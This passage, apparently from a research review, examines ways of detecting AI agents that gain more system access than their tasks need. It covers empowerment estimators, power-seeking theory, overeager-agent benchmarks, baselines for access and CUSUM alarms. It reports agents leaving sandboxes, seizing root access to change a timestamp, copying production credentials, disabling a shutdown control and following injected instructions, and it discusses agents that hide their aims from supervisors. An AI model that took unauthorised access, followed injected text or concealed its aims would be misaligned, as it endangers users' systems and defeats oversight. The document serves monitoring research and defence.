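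This result is still useful for one part of the warning sign. It suggests that a program can learn from transcripts alone that some actions open up more of a system than others, without anyone listing those actions in advance. Someone would then have to judge whether the agent was allowed to take them.

### From completed runs to a live warning

Song and colleagues trained the estimator on completed runs. They suggest that it could track agents during deployment, but their experiments did not test this. The main difficulty is that an action's score depends on what the agent observes afterwards, which a live monitor doesn't have yet. The monitor could wait several steps for those observations, but an agent can do a lot of damage in the meantime.

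A faster option is to train another network to predict the score from the current situation, without seeing what comes next. Garg and colleagues did this with a small network for one of the methods they compared. A company could adapt the idea to score each tool call as the agent makes it.

The network would still depend on earlier runs. EELMA learned from hundreds of runs on the same few websites, where agents logged in repeatedly. If no agent has ever opened the company's payroll system, the network has no examples of what happens after an agent gets the credentials for it. The company would therefore have very little data on the rare gains that worry it most, even if it had plenty on routine ones.

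The estimates also depend on which runs are used. Typing the right password scores zero if every run includes it, so if every agent in a batch took administrator rights in the same way, that step could look unimportant. An operator would probably get better results by training the estimator on runs that people had already reviewed and then applying it to new ones.

### High scores from outside websites and failed calls

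EELMA had mixed results as a measure of capability. On three of the four WebArena sites, agents with higher effective empowerment also earned more reward, which depended on both task completion and speed. There was no such relationship on the fourth, a shopping site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the rank correlation between effective empowerment and reward was a modest 0.39. The best of the simpler measures, the variety of pages an agent visited, had a correlation of 0.16.

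Two of the failures are more relevant to monitoring. One involved tasks on a sandboxed copy of Reddit. In 43 of 106 runs, an agent running Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available Chinese model, left the copy. It visited the real Reddit 130 times and Reddit's help pages 41 times, and opened a blank page 49 times. It did poorly on the tasks, but its empowerment score was about as high as those of GPT-4o-mini and o3. Song and colleagues regard the score as artificially inflated, though elsewhere they describe the same behaviour as genuine control that was irrelevant to the task.

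The high score is an error for someone comparing capabilities, but a security team might count it as a correct detection, because they would want to know that an agent had left its sandbox even if it was only confused about which Reddit to use. There is a good case for the security team's view, since the agent could affect what it saw on the outside sites and the measure detected this without a list of forbidden addresses.

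The score did badly as a detector, though. Qwen's score was unremarkable, and GPT-4o's was much higher at 0.71 bits, although GPT-4o left the sandbox less than half as often. An operator who investigated the highest score would have started with the wrong agent. Only the combination of a fairly high score and poor results suggested that something was odd about Qwen. Qwen also gained no new access, because its browser could open outside sites from the start. A simple rule against outside addresses would have caught every visit to them.

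The other failure came from τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests by calling software functions. Song and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen2.5 on it. On airline requests, larger models had higher empowerment estimates and succeeded more often. On retail requests, where all three succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time, the smaller models had higher estimates. They made up many different invalid calls, and each produced a different error message. Their actions influenced what they observed next, but only by changing which error they got.

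This reading is wrong for a monitor of access, since an agent that gets a hundred different error messages has gained no access. The same problem arose with the failing command whose error message raised its empowerment to a full bit. The operator could lower these scores by treating all error messages as one outcome. A burst of refused requests may be worth investigating for other reasons, but counting the refusals would detect it more directly.

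### Newer models and later uses

The models in these experiments are several generations old. On WebArena's original tasks, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3 succeeded 5% to 17% of the time, depending on the model and site. Much of the variation that EELMA measured came from agents getting lost or typing the wrong thing.

The scores would probably be less useful for monitoring more capable agents. In the login experiment, GPT-4o typed the wrong password more than half the time, which gave the estimator many failures to compare with the successes. A current agent would probably copy the password correctly almost every time. Typing the password would then be predictable from the page, so the score for that action would fall toward zero, even though it would give the agent just as much access to the site.

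No independent replication of the login experiment seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest later use is by Garg and colleagues, who adapted EELMA to simulated robots as a comparison for their own method. They tested it on recorded data from tasks such as walking through a maze and pushing a ball. The adapted version, apparently the one they call CF-Empowerment, gave reasonable but noisy estimates that captured only the coarser trends. Their own method learns a policy that tries to maximise influence, so its estimates reflect what an agent could do more than what it usually does. This is closer to what an early warning needs, but they have tested the method only on simulated movement tasks, which don't involve finding passwords.

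## Whether gaining access says anything about an agent's aims

According to a long-standing argument, growth in an agent's access is a poor guide to its goals, because agents with very different goals would all benefit from more access.

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully unless people design them carefully, because advanced systems will tend to share certain "drives". *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot, which would develop subgoals of acquiring more computing power to run its algorithms and more money to buy chess books and hire tutors.

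In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its best-known form, the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some things would help an agent achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes resources, better technology and self-preservation. For an agent on a company's network, credentials would be an obvious addition.

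### Power as average attainable value

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives a mathematical version of the argument. It defines an agent's power in state s as its average attainable utility over a distribution of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions R, and V*_R(s) is the attainable utility of s for R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front converts a discounted total into an average reward per step. AUP uses the same values, but it penalises changes in each one instead of averaging them.

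Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2. If it can choose between two states to stay in, it picks the better one, and its power is 2/3. With n states to choose from, all one step away, its power is n/(n + 1). Most of the increase comes from the first few options, since going from one state to two adds 0.17 and going from nine to ten adds less than 0.01.

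### Counting goals

The paper's main results concern which actions "most" goals favour. We start with any goal, reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting goals favour each action. If the futures that follow one action include a relabelled copy of the futures that follow another, and the agent can't reach either set by a different route, then at least as many of these goals favour the first action as the second. This holds whichever goal we start with. The relabelling is the "symmetry" that the theorems require.

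Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. A goal that assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes has six versions:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
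| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Four of the six versions favour going right. For each version that favours death, swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's gives a version that favours survival, and these swaps never produce the same version twice. So at least twice as many versions favour survival as favour death. The same argument applies to shutdown, because it is a single state that the agent can never leave.

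These results are about keeping options, which differs slightly from gaining access. If the build-repair agent can take administrator rights at any time, it has the same long-run options whether it takes them now or later, so most goals give it no reason to take them before it needs them. The theorem applies more strongly when the agent is about to lose the opportunity, for instance because an engineer is closing the route. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* also includes an environment where most goals are better achieved without gaining power. This can happen because power is an average across goals, so a few goals with very high values can raise it.

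### Imperfect and trained agents

Real agents don't follow optimal policies, but Turner and Tadepalli show that the counting argument needs only a weaker property, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if, for every setting that leads it to choose from a smaller set of outcomes, there are n ways to rearrange the setting that each lead it to choose from a larger set instead. If the rearranged settings are all distinct, at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. The result covers agents that learn by trial and error and even some that choose at random, but not an agent that always does the same thing.

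Turner and Tadepalli's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a player explores a series of rooms. Far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most ways of rewarding the final screen favour leaving. The learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so no change of reward can make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will produce agents that are easier to retarget, and so more likely to seek power. If so, gains in access should become more common as agents improve, whatever their goals.

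Developers also don't choose goals at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses this by considering only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent could have learned to pursue either the coin or the end of the level. When someone moves the coin, the agent ignores it and runs to the end.

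Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. Rearranging the rewards for states that the agent never visited in training doesn't affect whether a goal fits that training. For any goal that favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent could keep revisiting produces a goal that favours continuing. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour continuing, or at least 90% when n is nine.

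The proof assumes that training picks one of these goals at random, that rewards are never negative and that the agent cares enough about later rewards. It also assumes that the agent can't return to any state it saw in training, which seems unrealistic for an agent that has used the same command line thousands of times. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the fair point that this result replaces the assumption of an optimal agent with another idealisation, and that Turner himself has argued that trained agents don't necessarily optimise their reward.

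### Objections to the counts

Counting rearranged goals treats them all as equally likely, but training is much more likely to produce some than others. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the count therefore tells us little about how any actual agent will behave. He uses himself as an example. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of those values would make him prefer one of the crimes, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a criminal.

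Thorstad also describes "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland replaces the single shutdown state and is large enough, most goals favour going there, even if the agent would only count sheep. A sensible agent would arguably treat all these states as equivalent, but then the number of states doesn't settle what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support too. The scratch folder with a thousand trivial files caused the same problem for empowerment.

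Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that agents making real decisions can care about how they reach a result, which also affects which outcomes to count. Suppose the build-repair agent can decline administrator rights, or take them and then either just finish the repair, read the secrets store or go on to the production database. If a goal depends only on what finally happens to the systems, finishing the repair is the same outcome with or without the rights, so no such goal favours declining them. If a goal can also favour a repair that stays within the rules, there are four outcomes, and a random ranking puts the authorised repair first a quarter of the time. Developers try to train agents to care about staying within the rules, so the actual share of agents that prefer the authorised repair should be well above a quarter.

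Gallow's main objection is that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. An agent that wants only to deliver milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and acquire resources on the way. He finds that randomly chosen desires create a bias toward choices that lead to more choices later, but no general bias toward acquiring resources or staying alive. For example, an agent might choose to play Russian roulette if surviving each round gave it another decision to make.

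Sharadin adds in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that these arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For instance, it is unclear whether reading a key promotes a goal if the agent never uses the key.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) responds to some of this by arguing that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. An agent with such goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise misbehaviour, and would therefore earn high rewards. This argument doesn't depend on counting, but it does assume that the agent has already developed broad, misaligned goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, much as a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors. They consider it unsettled exactly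 how strong the convergence arguments are.

Much of this dispute is about whether AI systems would take enough power to cause a catastrophe. An access monitor is meant to catch much smaller acquisitions, such as an agent with an ordinary job picking up a key because it is useful and easy to get. Thorstad's own comparison is consistent with that, since he happily accepts a salary but wouldn't rob a bank. Testing agents is the best way to find out how often they take access they shouldn't.

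### Tests of language models

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to submit a computing job before a deadline and could use an account with higher limits that it had not been assigned. In another, it could take another team's cloud credits without approval. Each model ran eight versions of each task three times, and the agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

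Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, or about 33 more runs out of 210. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. An unauthorised gain in access may therefore be a sign that the agent can't complete its task as set up, which is useful for an operator to know but has little to do with the agent's deeper aims.

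The rate also varied by model. It was 17% for two Gemini models, which accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, and 2.2% for the other eight models combined. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues use "instrumental convergence behaviour" as a label for the type of action and don't infer a cause from it. Some of the shortcuts, such as disabling a shutdown control, didn't involve access.

Earlier tests found very different rates of risky behaviour. PropensityBench reported that agents frequently chose high-risk tools under pressure, whereas Hopman and colleagues reported low rates of scheming in realistic scenarios that included opportunities to acquire resources. In the second study, behaviour was very sensitive to short additions to the prompt that encouraged the agent to act independently. A rate measured in one setting is probably a poor guide to the rate in another.

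Other tests score what a model writes. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses six subtasks on reasoning about things like hacking computer systems and evading shutdown, and a second model judges each response. The paper cautions that a high score does not establish that the model has a corresponding internal goal. A high score would be even weaker evidence that the model would take access during a real task.

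### The likelihood ratio

To work out how strongly a gain in access points to a bad aim, an operator can compare how often it happens with and without one:

odds after = odds before × P(gain | bad aim) / P(gain | ordinary aim)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the gain provides no evidence either way.

Suppose one run in 1,000 involves an agent with a bad aim. If such agents gain access in 90% of their runs and other agents in 60% of theirs, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Seeing an agent gain access then raises the chance that it has a bad aim from 0.1% to about 0.15%, which would hardly justify an investigation. The stronger the instrumental convergence thesis is, the closer both percentages are to 100% and the closer the ratio is to 1.

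Counting just the excess expansion should help only if ordinary agents respect limits. An agent that cared only about repairing the build might also take extra access in case it proved useful. The shortcut rates from *Instrumental Choices* can serve as rough figures for how often ordinary agents do this. If agents with bad aims took excess access in half of their runs, they would do so about 23 times as often as the eight more careful models and 3 times as often as the two Gemini models. The chance of a bad aim after a gain would then be 2.3% for the more careful models and 0.3% for the Gemini models. An operator would therefore need to know how the particular model normally behaves before drawing any conclusion from a gain.

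The 50% figure is a guess and could be much too high, because an agent that hides its aims while it expects supervision would avoid conspicuous gains in access. If such agents took excess access in only 1% of runs, the ratio for the more careful models would be below one half, and a gain would be slight evidence that the agent's aim was ordinary.

### Root access to set the time on a post

An agent can take extensive access for a trivial purpose. In one case from OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 intrusion by its agents, an agent in training had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site with an "updated" time of noon on 22 April 2025. The interface had no way to set the time. After exploring its environment widely, the agent found that its browser had root privileges, meaning full administrative control of the machine. It used them to give itself root access and then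 changed the post's time.

A monitor tracking the access the agent held would have recorded a very large gain, and an operator might reasonably have suspected an attack. But the agent used its new access to do what the instructions asked. It is also debatable whether the gain was excess, since the agent had no ordinary way to meet the requirement, though nobody had authorised it to take over the machine.

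In cases like this one, the agent received a positive reward, which can reinforce the behaviour. OpenAI's later review found that such out-of-bounds probing increased during one training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the July intrusion. The models did this especially often when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. Training of this kind makes a gain in access weaker evidence of a bad aim, because agents with ordinary aims also learn to take access. It also makes such gains more frequent, and each one leaves an agent able to do more damage.

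### Exposure without intent

A gain in access can be a useful warning even if it is not evidence of the agent's intent. It can measure exposure, meaning how much damage would follow if the agent made a mistake, had a bad goal or came under an attacker's control.

Suppose that in one build-repair run in 1,000, the agent confuses the two databases and issues a command to delete the production one. The command fails without the production key, but with the key it causes a loss of, say, $2 million. Reading the key therefore raises the expected loss from zero to $2,000 per run, even if every agent has the same harmless aim. The agent always gains access before a loss of this kind, but 999 of every 1,000 runs in which it reads the key end without one.

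If a gain in access is a sign of intent, the operator should look for other evidence of what the agent is trying to do, and perhaps review other runs of the same model. If it is a measure of exposure, the operator can withdraw the access, or require approval before the agent uses it, without finding out why the agent took it. Either step would have been right for the agent with root access, even though it was only trying to change a timestamp.

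Testing whether access is a sign of intent also takes different evidence from testing whether it measures exposure. Researchers testing for intent need agents whose aims they already know, such as agents they have deliberately trained to have bad ones. Researchers testing for exposure need to know what each credential opens, how often agents make serious mistakes and how much harm those mistakes would do. A company can estimate most of this from its own systems and past incidents, so exposure is probably the better basis for an alarm.

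## Separating the access a task needs from the access it does not

Even an alarm based on exposure has to ignore the access that a job requires. Nearly every agent that repairs the build will read the staging token, and if the alarm went off each time, people would soon stop responding to it. Measuring only the excess expansion avoids this:

excess = gained − (needed ∪ authorised)

"Gained" is everything the agent has acquired since the run began. The formula removes anything the task needs and anything a person has authorised. *SkillScope* (2026), a framework for restricting the packaged procedures, or "skills", that agents use, applies a stricter test. It constrains actions that the task does not permit and actions that the task permits but does not require. By that test, the staging token would count against an agent if nobody had authorised its use. This strictness makes sense for deciding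 whether to allow an action, but the looser rule is probably better for an alarm, because access that a job needs or that someone deliberately granted is seldom worth investigating.

### Five baselines for one repair

The formula is only as good as the baseline, and a company could get one from at least five places.

An agent that did nothing would finish with access to only the repository and the build server, the same access it started with. Against this baseline, the staging database, the secrets store and the production database all count as excess. The comparison requires no knowledge of the job, so it also counts any new access the job needs as excess.

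The company could instead use the access it declared at the start as the baseline. Suppose its single list for all build jobs includes the secrets store, because some jobs sign software with a key kept there, but omits the staging database by oversight. Comparing the agent's access with this list would flag the staging database even though the repair needs it, and would miss the unneeded access to the secrets store. Declarations are often far too broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. It also describes a common kind of GitHub token that gives an agent about 40 tools in every repository its user can access, although summarising one repository's open issues takes only two. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues for deriving permissions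 from the developer's task, so that an agent fixing a failing test does not also get write access to the pipeline that builds and releases the software.

To find the least access that suffices, the company can run an experiment. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, define how necessary a tool is by taking it away:

necessity = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

In one experiment, an assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Its success rate fell from 93% to 5% without the tool for reading cloud files, and to 8% without the tool for creating a report. Removing the command line made no detectable difference, even though the assistant had used it in 31% of its unrestricted runs, because it could read copies of the logs elsewhere. The same experiment on the build repair would probably show that the agent needs the staging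 token but not administrator rights.

If two tools can replace each other, removing one at a time makes both look unnecessary, although the agent needs one of them. Luo and colleagues therefore also remove tools in combination, and train a model to predict the results of combinations they haven't tried. Its predictions were 88.7% accurate when one or two tools were missing and 81.4% when most were. The results also depend on the definition of success. If the agent could make the test pass by replacing the staging database with a fake one, the token would look unnecessary, even if the engineers wanted a test against the real one.

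Records of similar past runs take less effort to use, but the command-line example shows how they can mislead. Judging necessity by how often agents had used a tool was only 66.8% accurate when one or two tools were missing, and 55.4% when most were. If agents had taken administrator rights in 31% of earlier build repairs, a company that accepted any access used in more than a fifth of past runs would treat those rights as normal. The baseline would then expand as agents took unneeded access more often. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a more careful way to use such records. When an agent repeatedly requests the same access, its owner reviews whether to make the access permanent, and the requests count as evidence of need but not of safety.

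The last baseline is what the user would approve. Zhou and Zhang note that users' preferences, whether a system asks for them or predicts them, can supply information that a task description leaves out. An engineer would presumably approve access to the staging database and refuse access to the production one. The engineer's answer on administrator rights is harder to predict because it may depend on when somebody asks. The engineer might refuse in advance but click "yes" halfway through the task, when the agent says it is stuck. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, according to a company figure cited in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. A system that learned from those clicks would predict that users approve almost any request.

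The table applies these assumptions to the build repair, with the engineer answering prompts during the run.

| Baseline | Staging database | Secrets store | Production database | Excess systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing | excess | excess | excess | 3 |
| Access declared at the start | excess | allowed | excess | 2 |
| Least access that suffices | allowed | excess | excess | 2 |
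| Similar past runs | allowed | allowed | excess | 1 |
| What the user approves | allowed | allowed | excess | 1 |

All five baselines flag access to the production database, so an alarm for that gain hardly depends on which baseline is used. But the agent gains that access last, which leaves the least time to respond. An alarm for administrator rights would come earlier, but only some of the baselines flag them. The least access that suffices for the task is the most sensible baseline here, and also the hardest to determine.

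### Why the needed access is hard to list

A developer can list the permissions a phone app needs because the app has a fixed set of functions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model in effect represents all possible programs at once, so it has no single function to list permissions for. An agent's needs can also change during a task. The repair agent might discover that the test fails because the staging tables are out of date, and rebuilding them could require a permission that nobody foresaw. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends adjusting an agent's permitted scope as its task evolves and requiring explicit authorisation for any escalation.

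The access a task needs depends on more than which systems the agent can use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes which tools an agent can see from whether the current step needs a tool, what the agent asks the tool to do, how much data comes back, and what a helper agent receives. It adds that a task description can leave the scope ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to a broader scope than the user intended.

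*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a banking example in which a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The agent needs to change scheduled payment 7 to the new amount. An instruction hidden in the notice tells it to redirect payment 6 to an attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a list of needed tools would allow both. Counting whole systems in the build repair has the same fault, since the staging token might let the agent delete every table when the test needs to read only one.

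Sharma and colleagues use an existing reference solution to label each possible call as required, permitted or excess. They also weight excess calls by harm. A reversible action that affects only the user, such as an unnecessary read, has a weight of 1, and an irreversible one that affects money or another person has a weight of 27. Weights like these would help with a fault of empowerment, which counts test data and customer records equally, at one bit each. But most real jobs have no reference solution, because a company that already had one might not need the agent.

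Even when people know what they want to allow, it can be hard to turn that into rules a computer can apply. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) gave a language model written requirements and had it produce the rules in one attempt. For policies meant to deny something, the rules were wrong 62.5% of the time. A typical error turns a permission for the nurse assigned to a patient into a permission for every nurse.

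### Unrequested actions on harmless tasks

A rough list of the access a task needs might be good enough if agents rarely did more than the task required. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do more than they are asked, using Overeager-Gen, a benchmark of 500 scenarios in which a user makes a harmless request that an agent can fulfil without exceeding its authorisation. In one scenario, the user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to tidy up a folder, and it deleted all five files: two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some production credentials.

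An action counts as overeager if the user did not authorise it and it either changes something or reads from a place the scenario marks as sensitive. Fixed rules check for such actions in a record of the agent's commands, its internal tool calls, and the files before and after the run. A person re-examined 50 runs and found that the rules had missed no overeager ones, but that about a quarter of the runs they flagged were not overeager.

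The best-known result comes from a separate set of 76 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt included a statement of what the user had authorised. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 took no unauthorised actions with the statement, but took them in 13 of the 76 runs (17.1%) without it. Removing the statement raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with a third model. These scenarios were especially sensitive to the statement. In the main benchmark, which also varied factors such as the style of the request and the number of distracting files, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

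Qu and colleagues treat this effect as a problem for benchmarks, because an agent can follow the wording of the statement without working out the boundaries for itself. Operators have good reason to write the scope down, because doing so seems to reduce excess actions at least somewhat and gives the monitor a baseline.

The same team's next benchmark, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the measured rate depends on what counts as excess. It tested four coding agents with five models each, and 19.51% of the 10,000 runs were overeager. Rates for individual agent-model pairs ranged from 4.80% to 57.20%. OpenHands had the lowest rates in the earlier benchmark but the highest average in this one. With Sonnet 4.6, its rate rose from 1.1% to 42.8%. One likely reason is that SNARE also counts any unrequested addition or deletion of a file, including changes the user might have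 welcomed. It also concentrates on the scenarios most likely to cause trouble, so its rates measure how often testers can provoke overeager behaviour, and ordinary users would probably see less of it.

These figures are only indirect evidence for an access monitor, because actions like deleting a file give the agent no new access. Of the 24 categories, hoarding credentials is the closest to gaining access. In one SNARE scenario, a user asked for a database migration, and all four agents opened a file of production credentials and copied them into their output. Both benchmarks also cover only boundaries that someone could list before the run, so they leave out cases where an agent's needs emerge during the work.

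### Powerful tools after a temporary error

A failed step can make an agent seem to need more access than it does. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three with broader powers, and any of the six could do the job alone. The first call to an ordinary tool returned a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. An agent made an over-privileged choice if it used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

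Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 stayed below 10%. Errors clearly affected even the more careful models. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool in 5 tasks straight away, in 13 after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two. This is consistent with what Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found, that agents took more shortcuts when the official route was blocked.

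Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the tasks on eight models and labelled each tool by how powerful it was. The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, whereas labels about response time did not help. On most models, however, the agent mainly just tried all the ordinary tools before using a powerful one. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege to the labels worked better. With the best-performing model, the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

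These agents had all six tools from the start, so the experiments measured how they used access, not how their access grew. The results still matter for the baseline, because the least access an agent needs for a task depends on how often it is willing to retry. An agent that gives up after one error will seem to need administrator rights for a task it could have finished by trying again. A monitor could look for an error just before a gain in access. The error would not excuse the gain, but it would give the reviewer a likely explanation.

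### From a measure to an alarm

Suppose the operator has settled on a baseline and can score the excess at each step in bits. The simplest alarm goes off when a single step's score is high enough. Another adds up all the excess since the start and goes off when the total reaches a threshold. A third keeps a running sum that falls back when nothing happens. Statisticians call this CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

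Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the excess at step t and S starts at zero. The allowance k is the excess per step that the operator is willing to ignore. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h.

The table applies this to a longer version of the build repair, in which the agent also finds the payroll key that an engineer left in the secrets store. To keep the numbers simple, each unneeded system adds one bit. The allowance is 0.25 and the threshold is 1.5.

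| Step | Action | Excess bits | Total | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the staging token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Takes administrator rights | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Runs the test | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Reads the production key | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | Reads the payroll key | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |

The running sum sets off the alarm at step 5. With the same threshold, the total would have set it off at step 4, and no single jump would have set it off. Lowering the threshold for single jumps to one bit would catch the administrator rights at step 2, but it would also set off the alarm every time the baseline was wrong about one system.

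The allowance is useful when the scores are noisy. If each step's score is 0.05 bits too high on average, the total reaches 1.5 bits after 30 steps even if the agent has gained no access, whereas the running sum stays near zero. But the allowance also removes real gains from the sum while the agent still has the access. If an agent gains one unneeded bit every four steps, the sum rises to 0.75 and falls back to zero before the next gain. At that pace, the agent could collect every key in the company without setting off the alarm.

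Scoring all the excess access the agent holds at each step, not just what it has newly gained, fixes this. The scores become 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the running sum reaches 1.5 at step 3, before the agent reads the production key. However, a single unneeded bit now sets off the alarm if the agent keeps it for two steps. That may be reasonable for administrator rights, which an agent can give back, but it can't give back a password it has read, so the score can't fall until the company changes the password.

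The budget in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* works in nearly the same way. Each minute that an agent holds access above its baseline uses up part of the budget. Write access uses three times as much as read access, and administrator access nine times as much. The rate also rises as a session comes closer to combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things. In the worked example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 per minute. The amount used is therefore a running sum with an allowance of 5 per minute and a threshold of 600. When the sum reaches the threshold, the system withdraws all access above the baseline.

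In a simulation with these illustrative numbers, an agent fixing a build started with read access, requested write access only when it was ready to use it, and released both afterwards. This used 93 units, while requesting both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. When a hidden instruction told another agent to collect private code and publish it, the agent held access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before its budget ran out, which was plenty of time to read them. The budget only limited how much code the agent could collect, and a fixed rule against combining sensitive data with a public channel stopped it from publishing the code.

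Other proposals add up risk over a session but don't measure access. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, describe conversations in which every message scores below the limit for a single message, but the session as a whole scores above the session limit. *SafeDream* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, with the average score in harmless conversations as the allowance. When the sum is high but below the threshold, the system examines the conversation more closely before deciding. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies the same kind of sum to how surprising an agent's behaviour is.

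*SafeDream* cites a 1986 proof that CUSUM gives the shortest detection delay for a given rate of false alarms. The result may not apply directly to agents, because each action depends on earlier ones. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for changes in how the scores behave given what came before.

An operator can set the threshold from past runs. *CURA* (2026), an alarm for agents that operate a computer, sets its threshold using only successful runs, so it needs no examples of failure. An operator could, for example, record the highest running sum in each of 99 harmless runs and set the alarm to go off above the fifth-highest. A new harmless run of the same kind would then have at most a 5% chance of setting it off. The past runs must be harmless as well as successful, because overeager agents usually finish the job, and including their runs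 would set the threshold too high to catch similar behavior. Overman and Bayati's method instead keeps adjusting its strictness as reports of harm arrive.

### Why not simply block the excess?

An obvious objection to measuring excess access is that a company that can list the access a task needs could grant only that access, leaving no excess to measure. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes a strong case for doing so. An agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however capable or deceptive it is. Companies never managed to reset an employee's permissions for every task, but an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the job.

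There is good evidence that limiting agents to the access a task needs helps. Luo and colleagues cut the average number of tools available for a kind of task from 45.7 to 9.9, while the success rate fell only from 79.4% to 78.2%. In 486 attempts to hijack the agents with hidden instructions, the share that led to at least one high-risk action fell from 58.2% to 6.1%. If a company knows that a job will never need the production key, it should withhold the key rather than rely on an alarm.

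But enforcement must be flexible when an agent's needs emerge during the work. *Trident* (2026) sets a fixed ceiling on access for each task and a narrower policy beneath it, which widens as the user confirms more actions. For example, the ceiling might allow an agent to pay a known supplier, but only after the user confirms the payment. The ceiling therefore permits access that the agent doesn't have at the start and that many runs won't need. An alarm can monitor this additional access, whereas blocking all of it would stop legitimate work.

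If the list of needed access is too short, enforcement breaks the job, while an alarm takes up a few minutes of somebody's time, although those minutes add up if ordinary work often sets it off. An operator can therefore use a tighter list for the alarm than for the block. Sharma and colleagues tested five systems that restrict agents and found that one was strict partly because it refused calls that its tasks were entitled to make. Two others left almost the same amount of excess access open, but agents' task completion rates under them differed by 37 percentage points.

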